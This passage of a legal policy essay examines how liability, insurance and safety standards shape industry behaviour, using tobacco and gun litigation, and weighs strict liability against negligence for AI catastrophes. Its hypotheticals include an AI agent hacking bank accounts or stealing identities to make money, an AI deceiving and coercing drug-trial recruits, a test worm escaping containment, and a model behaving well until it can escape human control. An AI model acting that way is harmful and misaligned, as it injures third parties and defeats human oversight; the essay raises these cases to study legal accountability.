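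The timeline offers little evidence that liability made companies favor security rules. Lawsuits became a serious threat after the California law of 2002. Schwarcz and Wolff do not describe companies starting to ask for such rules after that, and fear of lawsuits led many to disclose less. In 2022 President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but the requirement had still not taken effect in 2025. Wolff links the government's more active role to an attack on a major American oil pipeline, which is a likelier cause than private lawsuits.

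### Why the Harvard files were more useful

| | Anaesthesia | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of loss | 11 major accidents in about a million operations at Harvard | Frequent, though companies conceal many incidents |
| Data | 13 years of one insurer's losses, open to the doctors writing the standards | Claims files that often omit which safeguards were in place |
| Agreement on what works | Most anaesthetists already followed the main precautions | Some common controls, with little evidence on which matter most |
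| Source of harm | Similar mistakes, repeated | Attackers who adapt |
| Largest single loss | One patient | Many policyholders at once |

The frequency of losses does not explain the difference. Cyberattacks are far more common than major anaesthetic accidents, so cyber insurers should in principle have had more to learn from. The Harvard committee had only a few disasters to study, but it could find out what had gone wrong in each, and most anaesthetists would have recognized the remedy. If detailed investigation can make up for a small number of cases, insurers could set useful standards for AI even with a short claims record.

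Schwarcz and Wolff nevertheless expect insurance for most AI risks to follow the same pattern as cyber insurance. There are many incidents that developers do not have to report, and a company attacked with malicious software may never discover that AI helped write it. Experts broadly favor audits and testing, but they do not agree on which safeguards work best. Self-driving cars are an exception, because crashes are hard to hide and may be common enough for insurers to model.

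Trout replied to them for the Institute for Law & AI, arguing for what he calls "engagement and intervention". He accepts that insurers are unlikely to regulate AI well by default, but he still proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance from a single supplier, ideally one that the developers own together. CRICO offers some support for this, because it belonged to the community it insured and most of its customers had no obvious reason to leave.

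But an insurer owned by AI developers would have to discover what a careful developer does, a problem CRICO did not face with anaesthetists. Its members' lawyers could also still keep damaging findings out of its files. Ordinary AI insurance would not necessarily make developers safer either. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Sharkey and Abraham expect the market to supply cover for AI, but Abraham has long doubted that insurers make their customers safer.

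Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests early, so that regulators and insurers have information to learn from. They note that the federal law on reporting cyberattacks came 20 years after California's law on data breaches, and blame the delay on the belief that insurers would collect the information themselves.

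## Tobacco and firearms: lawsuits that ended in regulation and in immunity

Lawsuits gave companies little reason to ask for rules on computer security, but in the late 1990s they changed what the American tobacco and gun industries wanted from Congress. States sued cigarette makers, and cities sued gun makers, to recover public money spent on the harm their products had done. The largest cigarette company came to support federal regulation, which Congress enacted in 2009. The gun industry sought immunity, and Congress granted it in 2005.

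### Forty years of failed suits, then the states

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in the 1950s, and for about 40 years they almost never won money. The companies argued that smokers had chosen to take the risk, and through the 1980s they denied that nicotine was addictive. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo from the industry's association that called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because a company could hardly claim that an addicted customer smoked by choice.

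A mild federal safety rule also gave the cigarette companies partial immunity. A 1965 act on cigarette warnings stopped states from requiring different ones, and courts later held that it also blocked some kinds of injury claim, according to McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*. In August 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the authority to regulate cigarettes, and Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued to stop it.

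In 1994 Mississippi became the first state to sue the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent on treating illnesses caused by smoking, and other states followed. The companies' argument that smokers had freely chosen to smoke worked poorly against the states, which had paid for the treatment without making that choice.

In June 1997 the major companies agreed to a national deal that would have given the FDA limited authority over tobacco. In return, the deal would have ended class actions against them and punitive damages (awards beyond the victim's loss, meant to punish or deter) for past conduct. Congress did not approve the deal, and a stricter Senate bill failed in 1998.

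The four largest companies then settled with 46 states in November 1998, without needing Congress. They agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years and to limit advertising that children might see. The annual payments continue in perpetuity, according to Massachusetts' summary, *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*. Spreading the cost over decades let the companies pay out of future sales, which is one way to collect more from a defendant than it could pay at once.

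The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in the companies' survival. McDaniel and Malone note that most states did not spend the money on tobacco control. New York received $583 million in 2025 and spent $39 million of state money on tobacco prevention that fiscal year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Actual Annual Tobacco Settlement Payments Received by the States, 1998-2025*.

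The settlement ended only the suits by state and local governments. The Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019) notes that the companies gained no protection from class actions, so they still had reason to fear being sued.

### Philip Morris asks for federal regulation

Philip Morris began discussing a new policy on regulation in October 1998, a month before the settlement. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA power over tobacco. Philip Morris had won its case, but it soon announced that it wanted Congress to pass some form of regulation.

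The company set out its terms in a March 2001 paper and in private talks with legislators. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Congress eventually passed in 2009, was stricter than those terms on several points.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Required text and color images on half of the front and back |
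| Labels such as "light" | Allowed | Banned without FDA permission |
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | Let the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
| Products sold as less risky | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population |
| Injury suits | No repeal of the 1965 limits | Kept the limits and otherwise left state product liability law alone |

The last row mattered a great deal to Philip Morris. When its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, learned that a senator's staff were drafting a bill to repeal the 1965 limits, he told them that the company would do everything in its power to kill it.

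A clause in the Act keeps its tobacco provisions from affecting anyone's liability under state product liability law. A company that obeys every FDA rule can therefore still lose a suit by a smoker, though compliance may help it argue that it took reasonable care. Philip Morris thus supported a costly rule without getting the usual reward, a safe harbor from lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits can explain that support only if the company expected some indirect benefit in court.

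### Lawsuits, reputation or advantage over rivals

McDaniel and Malone studied about 3,000 internal Philip Morris documents and concluded that the company supported FDA regulation mainly to repair its reputation. In a March 2001 speech, senior vice president Steve Parrish told the board that regulation was part of a plan to get people to see the company as normal and legitimate. A poll that month found that 50% of adults had an unfavorable view of Philip Morris, but the share fell to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation.

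Reputation and legal risk are hard to separate. Philip Morris's poor reputation came partly from evidence of its own deception, and jurors who think better of a company may award less against it. When the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed. Participants in focus groups commissioned by the company found it plausible that a tobacco company would support regulation to avoid litigation. This shows only what the public would believe about its motives, though the company did have good reason to want fewer suits.

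Executives also thought some regulation was inevitable. They expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to write a milder law than a later Democratic one would, which gave them a reason to act early even without lawsuits.

Most of the documents date from 2000 and 2001, when Philip Morris was backing two weak bills. In 2004 it endorsed a stronger bill that leading health groups also supported, but the archive then held no documents from that year to explain why. McDaniel and Malone, writing before the Act passed, thought the company probably knew the bill would fail. That suspicion looks weaker now, because the company kept supporting similar legislation until it became law.

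Rivals had a simpler explanation, which was that the bill would protect Philip Morris's lead in the market. The company sold 50.4% of American cigarettes at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. The article argued that restrictions on advertising would barely hurt Marlboro but crush smaller brands. A Morningstar analyst told Oneindia (2007) that Reynolds American did not want to be "stuck at 10 per cent market share with Camel". Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* reported that Reynolds' tobacco company called the bill the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades. Lorillard also opposed the bill, though it said it supported "reasonable regulation", according to CSP Daily News' *Obama Bound*.

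The opposition of these companies is the best evidence that liability was not the whole explanation. They had faced the same state suits and signed the same settlement, so lawsuits alone should have pushed them toward regulation too. Philip Morris had the most to lose in court, but as the market leader it also had the most to gain from the bill, and we can't determine from this comparison how much each contributed. Liability probably made the company willing to reconsider its position, and its market share made this particular law attractive.

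Liability became a serious threat to the tobacco industry between 1994 and 1997. The major companies first accepted some FDA authority in 1997, and Philip Morris began campaigning for it in 2000. The FDA's own claim to authority in 1996 could explain the 1997 deal, since the companies might have expected to lose in court. It explains the later campaign less well, because the Supreme Court had rejected that claim by then. The Act became law in June 2009, nine years after Philip Morris began its campaign. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), similar bills had passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008.

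### Smith & Wesson breaks ranks

Cities began suing gun makers while the states were negotiating with the tobacco companies. In 1998 Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun stores and 4 distributors. The city claimed that the industry had created a public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole, and should pay for the extra burden on its police, fire department and hospitals. According to the Congressional Research Service, New Orleans, Atlanta and Detroit also took part in such litigation.

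The federal housing department wanted a settlement that would change how companies designed and sold guns. According to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, the department's secretary, Andrew Cuomo, later recalled that a deputy called five manufacturers and got no reply until Ed Shultz, the chief executive of Smith & Wesson, responded in January 2000.

Smith & Wesson, then the largest American gun maker, signed an agreement on March 17, 2000. According to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2000), the company promised to put locks on all its guns and to build "smart gun" technology, which is meant to let only authorized users fire, into newly designed handguns. It also agreed to restrict how dealers sold its guns, including at gun shows.

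In return, cities and counties dropped the company from about 15 of 29 lawsuits, according to Hausman, a writer for the trade press. When buying guns for their police, another 28 local governments were to give preference to manufacturers that adopted the code.

The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* dismissed the deal as a sham. The center, which favors gun control, said Smith & Wesson already supplied trigger locks with its handguns and was working on smart guns. If so, the design rules required little that the company wasn't already doing, though the dealer rules could still have changed how it sold guns.

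The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main organization of American gun owners, condemned the agreement as "a futile act of craven self-interest". Gun owners and many dealers boycotted the company, and its sales fell. Its British owner sold it in May 2001, and the Bush administration abandoned the agreement, according to *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000, later updated), a statement by the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA.

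No other large manufacturer signed. One of Beretta's published reasons was legal (NRA-ILA, 2000). Any public official could sign the code, even one who had never sued, and every signer could enforce it, so Beretta feared exchanging a handful of lawsuits for hundreds of new ones. The company may have had other reasons to refuse, but the objection was sensible, because a settlement is worth little to a defendant if it creates more liability than it removes.

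### What the 2005 Act bars

The gun industry's supporters sought immunity from Congress. The House Judiciary Committee approved an immunity bill in April 2003 (*Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*, 2003), and a later version became law on October 26, 2005. The law bars suits against manufacturers, sellers and their trade associations over the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun (U.S. Code, *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms*, 2022). It applies to suits by governments as well as private plaintiffs, and it required courts to dismiss pending cases of this kind.

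A city might argue that a careful manufacturer would stop supplying a dealer whose guns repeatedly turn up at crime scenes. The Act bars that claim unless the case fits one of six exceptions. The most important exception covers a company that knowingly broke a state or federal law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one closely enough connected to it for the law to hold the company responsible. Victims can also sue a seller for giving a gun to someone it should have known was likely to misuse it. A person whose gun explodes in normal use can still sue over the defect, but the Act treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the sole cause of any injury, whatever the gun's design.

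The sponsor, Senator Larry Craig, denied that the Act gave immunity, citing its exceptions. But a company keeps its protection by not knowingly breaking laws it already had to obey, so this condition adds almost no burden. Congress removed a provision in earlier versions that would have allowed suits for gross negligence or recklessness. The Act did require dealers to supply a lock or storage device with each handgun, but this was a small demand because eight American manufacturers had begun providing child safety locks voluntarily in 1997.

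The exceptions have allowed some cases to proceed. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 argued that Remington had violated Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by marketing its Bushmaster rifle for illegal attacks. The state's supreme court let the case go ahead, and in 2022 the families settled for $73 million, which Remington's insurers paid because the company had gone bankrupt.

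Mexico was less successful when it sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in 2021, claiming they had knowingly helped traffickers supply drug cartels. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act barred the suit because Mexico had not plausibly alleged such help. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the ruling did not bar every claim.

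Removing liability may also have increased sales. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found the Act raised handgun production and sales but had little effect on rifles and shotguns. Shavell's analysis of activity levels predicts such an increase. A general surge in demand is a less likely explanation because the effect differed by type of gun, though buyers' tastes could have shifted for reasons unrelated to the law.

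### Why the results differed

Customers could punish Smith & Wesson for settling. Suppose a gun maker expects the city suits to cost it $10 million a year, and a settlement that ends half of them saves it $5 million. If the company earns 25 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, a boycott that reduces sales by $20 million wipes out the saving. Orders from police departments might make up some of the loss, but private buyers had many other brands to choose from, and an organization could tell them which one to avoid.

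Smokers had no comparable organization. Philip Morris also checked whether its business partners would object. Within three months its staff met representatives of 650 organizations, including retailers and wholesalers. By the company's own count, only 3% opposed its position and most were neutral. A tobacco company could therefore gain by breaking with the rest of its industry, because regulation might protect its market share, whereas the first gun company to do so lost customers to its competitors.

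Gun makers also had stronger allies. Philip Morris gave $8.1 million to the Republican Party between 1992 and 2001, but it wanted a regulatory law from politicians who usually opposed regulation. Its lobbyists had to show them polls suggesting that the issue mattered to suburban swing voters. The gun industry asked many of the same politicians for less liability, and the NRA's members gave them a reason to agree. The 2000 election also replaced the administration that had negotiated with Smith & Wesson.

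The public could more easily blame someone other than the manufacturer for gun deaths than for smoking deaths. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, and tobacco companies had misled their customers about the danger. The 2005 Act describes the harm from guns as "solely caused by others", meaning criminals. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who opposed the Act, objected that the law normally holds a careless company liable even if someone else is also at fault. An AI developer could use the gun industry's argument if its model had helped a criminal, but the argument would be weaker if the model had caused the harm without anyone misusing it.

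It is less clear how much money the gun industry stood to lose. Opponents of the Act said that only 57 of 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry. That count does not reflect the size of the claims, and supporters argued that a single successful case could destroy the industry. Most gun companies were private, so outsiders could not check their legal costs. Companies with few assets may be unable to pay a huge award, but they still have to pay lawyers. This gives them a reason to want immunity even when they would not pay for a safety rule.

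### When lawsuits lead to a demand for immunity

The threat of liability became serious for the gun industry in 1998. Smith & Wesson moved toward safety rules in March 2000, but the industry as a whole sought immunity instead and won it through a federal law in October 2005. Liability was clearly a cause of that law, whose opening section contains lengthy complaints about the suits. The law came seven years after the first city suits, compared with 15 years between the first state suit against tobacco companies and the tobacco law.

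Tobacco companies had also asked Congress to limit their liability. Philip Morris began campaigning for regulation on its own only after Congress failed to approve the companies' 1997 deal. Whether a company should hold out for immunity depends on its chance of getting it. By 2000, cigarette makers had reason to think their chances were poor, while gun makers could be much more optimistic, especially after that year's election. Companies that face new liability may conclude that seeking protection from lawsuits serves them better than supporting regulation, and some AI developers have already supported such protection.

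Immunity did not end the gun industry's lobbying. In 2021 New York required gun companies to use reasonable safeguards against theft and trafficking, so that companies that knowingly failed to do so could be sued under the Act's main exception. Andrew Cuomo, by then governor, signed the law, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge to it in June 2026. According to The Spokesman-Review's *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits*, New York says at least nine states have passed laws designed to satisfy the exception.

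That month Senator John Cornyn and 15 other Republicans introduced a bill to strengthen the immunity. A discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026) would preempt state laws like New York's, dismiss pending suits and make plaintiffs pay the legal costs of companies that successfully claimed immunity. The industry's trade association praised the bill in The Shooting Wire's *NSSF Praises SHOT Act Introduction to End Frivolous Public Nuisance Lawsuits* (2026). The Firearms Policy Coalition called it too weak in *FPC to Senate Pass Real PLCAA Reform Reject Cornyn's Flawed SHOT Act*, so the industry's allies were pressing for more protection than the industry had accepted.

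Who created a liability may affect whether an industry can get rid of it. City officials based their suits on public nuisance, a doctrine developed by judges, and in the 2005 Act Congress accused them of using the courts to bypass legislatures. Oil tanker owners could not make that complaint, because Congress had imposed their liability in 1990, and it did not back down when they threatened to stop trading. A federal law that made AI developers liable for catastrophes might be similarly hard to reverse. A state law would be easier to undo, since Congress could preempt it without reversing a decision of its own.

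## Strict liability or negligence for an AI catastrophe

If an AI catastrophe happened in the United States today, victims would have to rely mainly on state tort law and would probably need to prove that the developer had been careless. Some lawyers and campaigners want to replace this negligence rule with strict liability for the largest disasters. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, published a model bill that would do so. The choice of rule affects how much a developer spends on safety and whether it gains anything from a published safety standard.

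### What victims would have to prove today

van der Merwe and colleagues describe three disasters that could lead to lawsuits. In one, researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. In another, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. The last involves a criminal who builds a worm using a model with poor safeguards. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable for negligence in all three cases.

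Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability, the law on defective products, might spare some victims from proving carelessness, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. It also applies only to products that have been sold or otherwise distributed, so it would not cover the worm that escaped from a test or a model stolen from the company's servers. This gap matters because companies run their most powerful models internally. Ramakrishnan reports that one such model has already escaped from a frontier company and caused trouble outside it.

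Under negligence, victims must show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the harm. If a company skipped safety tests, victims must show that the tests would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have fixed or withheld the model. Weil thinks this may sometimes be impossible to prove. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In one case, a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a crewman who had fallen overboard and had not been seen for more than five hours. No one could prove that a search would have saved him, but an appeals court made the shipping company pay full damages.

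Negligence law mostly protects people and property, and it covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If a cyberattack shut down a power grid for a week, most of the harm might be lost business, and the developer might owe nothing for much of those losses.

When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this defense will often be weak, because AI companies acknowledge the risk of serious misuse. Florida's supreme court has held that an organization that keeps anthrax must guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. But other courts have protected gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable, so the outcome could depend on the state.

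The way a developer releases its model also affects what victims can prove. If a criminal used the model on the company's own servers, the company may have a record of it. If the criminal downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), victims may never find out which model was involved. As Ramakrishnan points out, the need to prove causation can therefore favor developers who release their weights, even though that is riskier.

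### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Victims could try to avoid having to prove carelessness by arguing that developing frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of tort law that many American judges follow, sets two conditions for such activities. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil argues that training frontier models clearly meets the second condition because it needs so much computing power, so the main issue is the size of the risk.

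Ramakrishnan expects the argument to face difficulties in court because judges generally apply this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, including foreign ones, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

There is a case for strict liability whatever courts would do now. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that under negligence, a company that carries out the standard tests is unlikely to be liable if someone breaks its safeguards and runs a massive scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. Because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, a company could follow every best practice and still release something very dangerous. Sometimes the responsible choice would be not to release the model at all, and strict liability gives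 a company a financial reason to consider that.

Ramakrishnan thinks this reading of negligence is too narrow, since courts can find that merely doing something is careless. Pennsylvania's supreme court has ruled that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions.

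But Weil worries about that defense. A drug that is too harmful for any patient is an easy case, whereas a frontier model may help millions of people and carry a small chance of disaster. A jury would have to decide whether the benefits justified the risk, but it might well ask instead whether the company had done the usual tests.

Weil also helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities without the user's knowledge. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if a human who did the same would have committed a tort, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen the conduct. The bill would cover an AI system's own misconduct but leave deliberate criminal misuse to ordinary negligence law.

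### The European rule for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

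The directive compensates individuals for injury and damage to private property, but it doesn't compensate businesses for their losses, so it wouldn't cover much of the cost of a large cyberattack. Safety standards are still of some value to developers, because courts consider the relevant safety requirements when deciding whether a product was defective.

### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's bill is a template for state legislatures. In Tsalidis (2026), *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, its author argues that developers of the most powerful models should face the same strict liability as people who carry on other ultrahazardous activities. The text of the bill, Tsalidis' *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable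 if a model caused any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deaths and injuries count whether they happen in a single event or add up over 12 months, so a hundred separate deaths in a year could qualify if the same developer's models caused them all.

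The bill applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of causing harm on this scale. The computing threshold is in brackets so that each state can change it. Related companies count as developers if they share day-to-day control over the work, but passive investors do not. A developer could not use the tanker owners' method of avoiding liability by moving a risky model into a small subsidiary that it still ran.

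Liability under the bill would be joint, so victims could collect everything from any frontier developer that contributed to the model. If two developers owed $50 billion and one could pay only $5 billion, the other would owe the remaining $45 billion. A company that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or a version derived from it. The bill would exempt businesses that only use, host, resell or build on someone else's model, though other laws would still apply to them. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to these businesses.

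Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the disaster. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. California already bars the autonomy defense.

The bill contains no safe harbor, liability cap or insurance requirement. Its findings state that liability for ultrahazardous activities applies even if a company followed industry practice. Without an insurance requirement, a developer with too few assets to cover the damages could still leave most of its victims unpaid.

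The lack of a safe harbor also weakens a developer's reason to support safety standards. The company in the earlier example has $50 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. If a standard that costs $0.3 billion to meet would reduce that chance to 1.5%, the public's expected loss would fall by $0.5 billion, more than the standard costs. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected liability would fall by just $0.25 billion, and it would have reason to oppose the standard. With a safe harbor, it would have reason to support the standard, because meeting it would remove the whole $1 billion of expected liability.

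A company that could pay the full $100 billion would save $0.5 billion by meeting the standard even without a safe harbor, so it would probably take the precaution and might support a rule that made its rivals do the same. The ARCH Act might therefore lead the richest developers to back standards, but it would give other developers a much stronger reason to seek a cap or a safe harbor.

A legislature could use that demand. A state that had passed the ARCH Act could later offer developers limited liability in exchange for high standards and compulsory insurance. It could not offer that trade if they had little liability to begin with. Employers accepted workers' compensation when facing a similar choice. But developers might prefer to ask Congress to preempt the state's law, as the gun industry did.

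### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability alone does not make a company account for losses larger than it can pay. To address this, Weil proposes charging the company for the risk of a catastrophe when its system causes a smaller accident of the same kind. He discussed the idea in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview about allowing lawsuits over "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

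Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. A court would order ordinary compensation for their injuries, then add punitive damages because the system had shown that it would deceive and coerce people, and a more capable system with the same fault could do far more harm.

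Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 million, but a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. Now suppose the model also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger. To charge the company for the catastrophe's whole expected loss through these near misses, courts would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for each one. A 1% chance of paying $10 billion is an expected cost of $100 million, so the company would take full account of the catastrophe.

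This works only if near misses are common. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a loss 1,000 times the largest insurable one. With only ten, the damages would probably not be enough to deal with the most extreme risks. He also notes that an AI system might behave well until it could escape human control, so there might be no warning. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing new models.

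Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In the example, a jury that estimated it at 0.1% instead of 0.01% would award $100 billion instead of $10 billion. Weil wants technical researchers to develop better ways to estimate such risks, but experts currently disagree by much more than a factor of ten.

American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards would satisfy due process if they significantly exceeded a single-digit multiple of the compensation. If the near miss did $50 million of harm, nine times that would be $450 million, less than a twentieth of the $10 billion that Weil's method requires. An accident would have to do about $1.1 billion of harm to support the full award, and that much harm could make it a catastrophe under the ARCH Act.

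The Court has occasionally allowed much larger multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award where compensation was only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its target far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Weil's proposal would charge a developer for endangering millions of such people. A fine paid to the state might be more likely to hold up in court, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

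Punitive damages are normally available only for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not meet that test, so a legislature would probably have to change the test for Weil's scheme to work as he intends. The scheme would also give companies a strong reason to conceal near misses, and courts can award damages only for those they learn about.

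### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability charges developers for the harm their models do without paying them for benefits to the public. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns how to steal from a digital wallet. He thinks almost no court would make the developer pay for the theft, and that a rule requiring it to pay would discourage companies from offering good lessons. Similarly, a company that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses might make its model refuse most questions about doses.

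Shavell and Weil would deal with this problem by subsidizing beneficial uses of AI. Ramakrishnan doubts that a general subsidy would help, because the developer would still save money by blocking each answer that might lead to a claim. Only a subsidy aimed at particular capabilities in particular circumstances would change that, and he does not expect a legislature to create or manage one.

The ARCH Act avoids many of these difficulties because it ignores small harms. The objection applies more strongly to tools that find weaknesses in software, because defenders use them to repair systems and attackers use them to cause disasters. Under negligence, a jury could consider the attacks that such a tool had helped prevent.

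Negligence can also produce more care than strict liability when a company cannot pay for the harm, as Shavell showed in his work on judgment-proof defendants. Ramakrishnan applies the point to a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three safety programs. The table combines the cost of each program with the damages the company would expect to pay, in millions of dollars. It assumes that victims can always prove carelessness.

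| Safety program | Cost of program | Chance of catastrophe | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if courts require "advanced" | Total under negligence, if courts require "comprehensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic program. Under a negligence rule, it chooses the advanced program if courts require only that, because it then owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. So far the numbers support Ramakrishnan's argument.

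He thinks negligence would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, but his figures do not support this. If courts require that program, the company is better off choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. It would need about $30 billion in assets for the comprehensive program to be the cheapest option, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. If the company thinks victims have less than an 80% chance of proving fault, it chooses the basic program even when courts require only the advanced one.

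Negligence has a clearer advantage inside the company. Under a negligence rule, a general counsel can tell the chief executive that following or exceeding best practice will help protect the company in court. Lawyers and compliance staff could not make that argument under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan fears they would have less influence over safety decisions.

By the same argument, companies have a reason to want published standards. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat failure to follow an industry's own safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, just as they do failure to follow regulations. Without published standards, a company has to guess what a jury will later consider reasonable.

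Negligence liability leads companies to support safety standards only when careless companies usually lose in court. Suppose victims of a disaster would have a 60% chance of winning against the $50 billion company if it had not met the $0.3 billion standard, and a 20% chance if it had. Meeting the standard would cut the company's expected liability from $0.6 billion to $0.15 billion. It would save $0.45 billion for $0.3 billion, so it should support the standard even without a formal safe harbor. If the victims' chances were instead 25% and 10%, the company would save only $0.175 billion and should oppose the standard.

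Companies may also worry that if one developer adopts a better precaution and others follow, courts could start to expect it from everyone. The anaesthetists' society became reluctant to write detailed standards partly because of their legal force, and AI developers could respond in the same way.

Either kind of liability can discourage a company from studying its own models. A safety test that reveals a danger may later help plaintiffs prove that the model caused the harm, or that the company knew about the risk and deserves punitive damages. This problem is especially serious for frontier AI because much of the expertise needed to understand the dangers is inside the companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate risks, or instruct courts to treat such investigations as evidence of care.

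Ramakrishnan suggests that a legislature could go further and make directors personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted. Directors would then have a strong personal interest in knowing what other companies were doing, and perhaps in agreeing on a common standard. He still doubts that any version of liability would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal for regulating AI through tort law and thought detailed regulation might be premature. He now calls for regulation before harm occurs, because highly dangerous capabilities have started to appear.

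### Whether developers already fear a catastrophe enough

Under either rule, liability may add little if developers already fear the other consequences of a catastrophe. A company whose model killed thousands of people would probably lose its customers and face harsh new regulation even if nobody could sue it.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the $50 billion company 80% of its value through lost business. Lawsuits could then take only the remaining $10 billion. A precaution that cut the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1% would be worth $0.4 billion to the company without liability and $0.5 billion with it.

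This weakens the argument about lobbying too. A safe harbor protects a company from lawsuits, but not from losing customers. If the company met the $0.3 billion standard in return for a safe harbor, it would still face a 1.5% chance of losing $40 billion of business, so its expected loss under strict liability would fall from $1 billion to $0.6 billion. After paying for the standard, it would gain only $0.1 billion, compared with $0.7 billion if lawsuits were its only risk.

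One reply is that companies fear a scandal partly because of lawsuits. A court can make a developer hand over internal documents, which may show that the developer caused a disaster people would otherwise have blamed on someone else. Ramakrishnan cites several studies that found that the damage litigation did to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it had to pay. Customers are also more likely to leave a company that harms them than one that harms strangers, and Weil thinks strangers most need the protection of liability.

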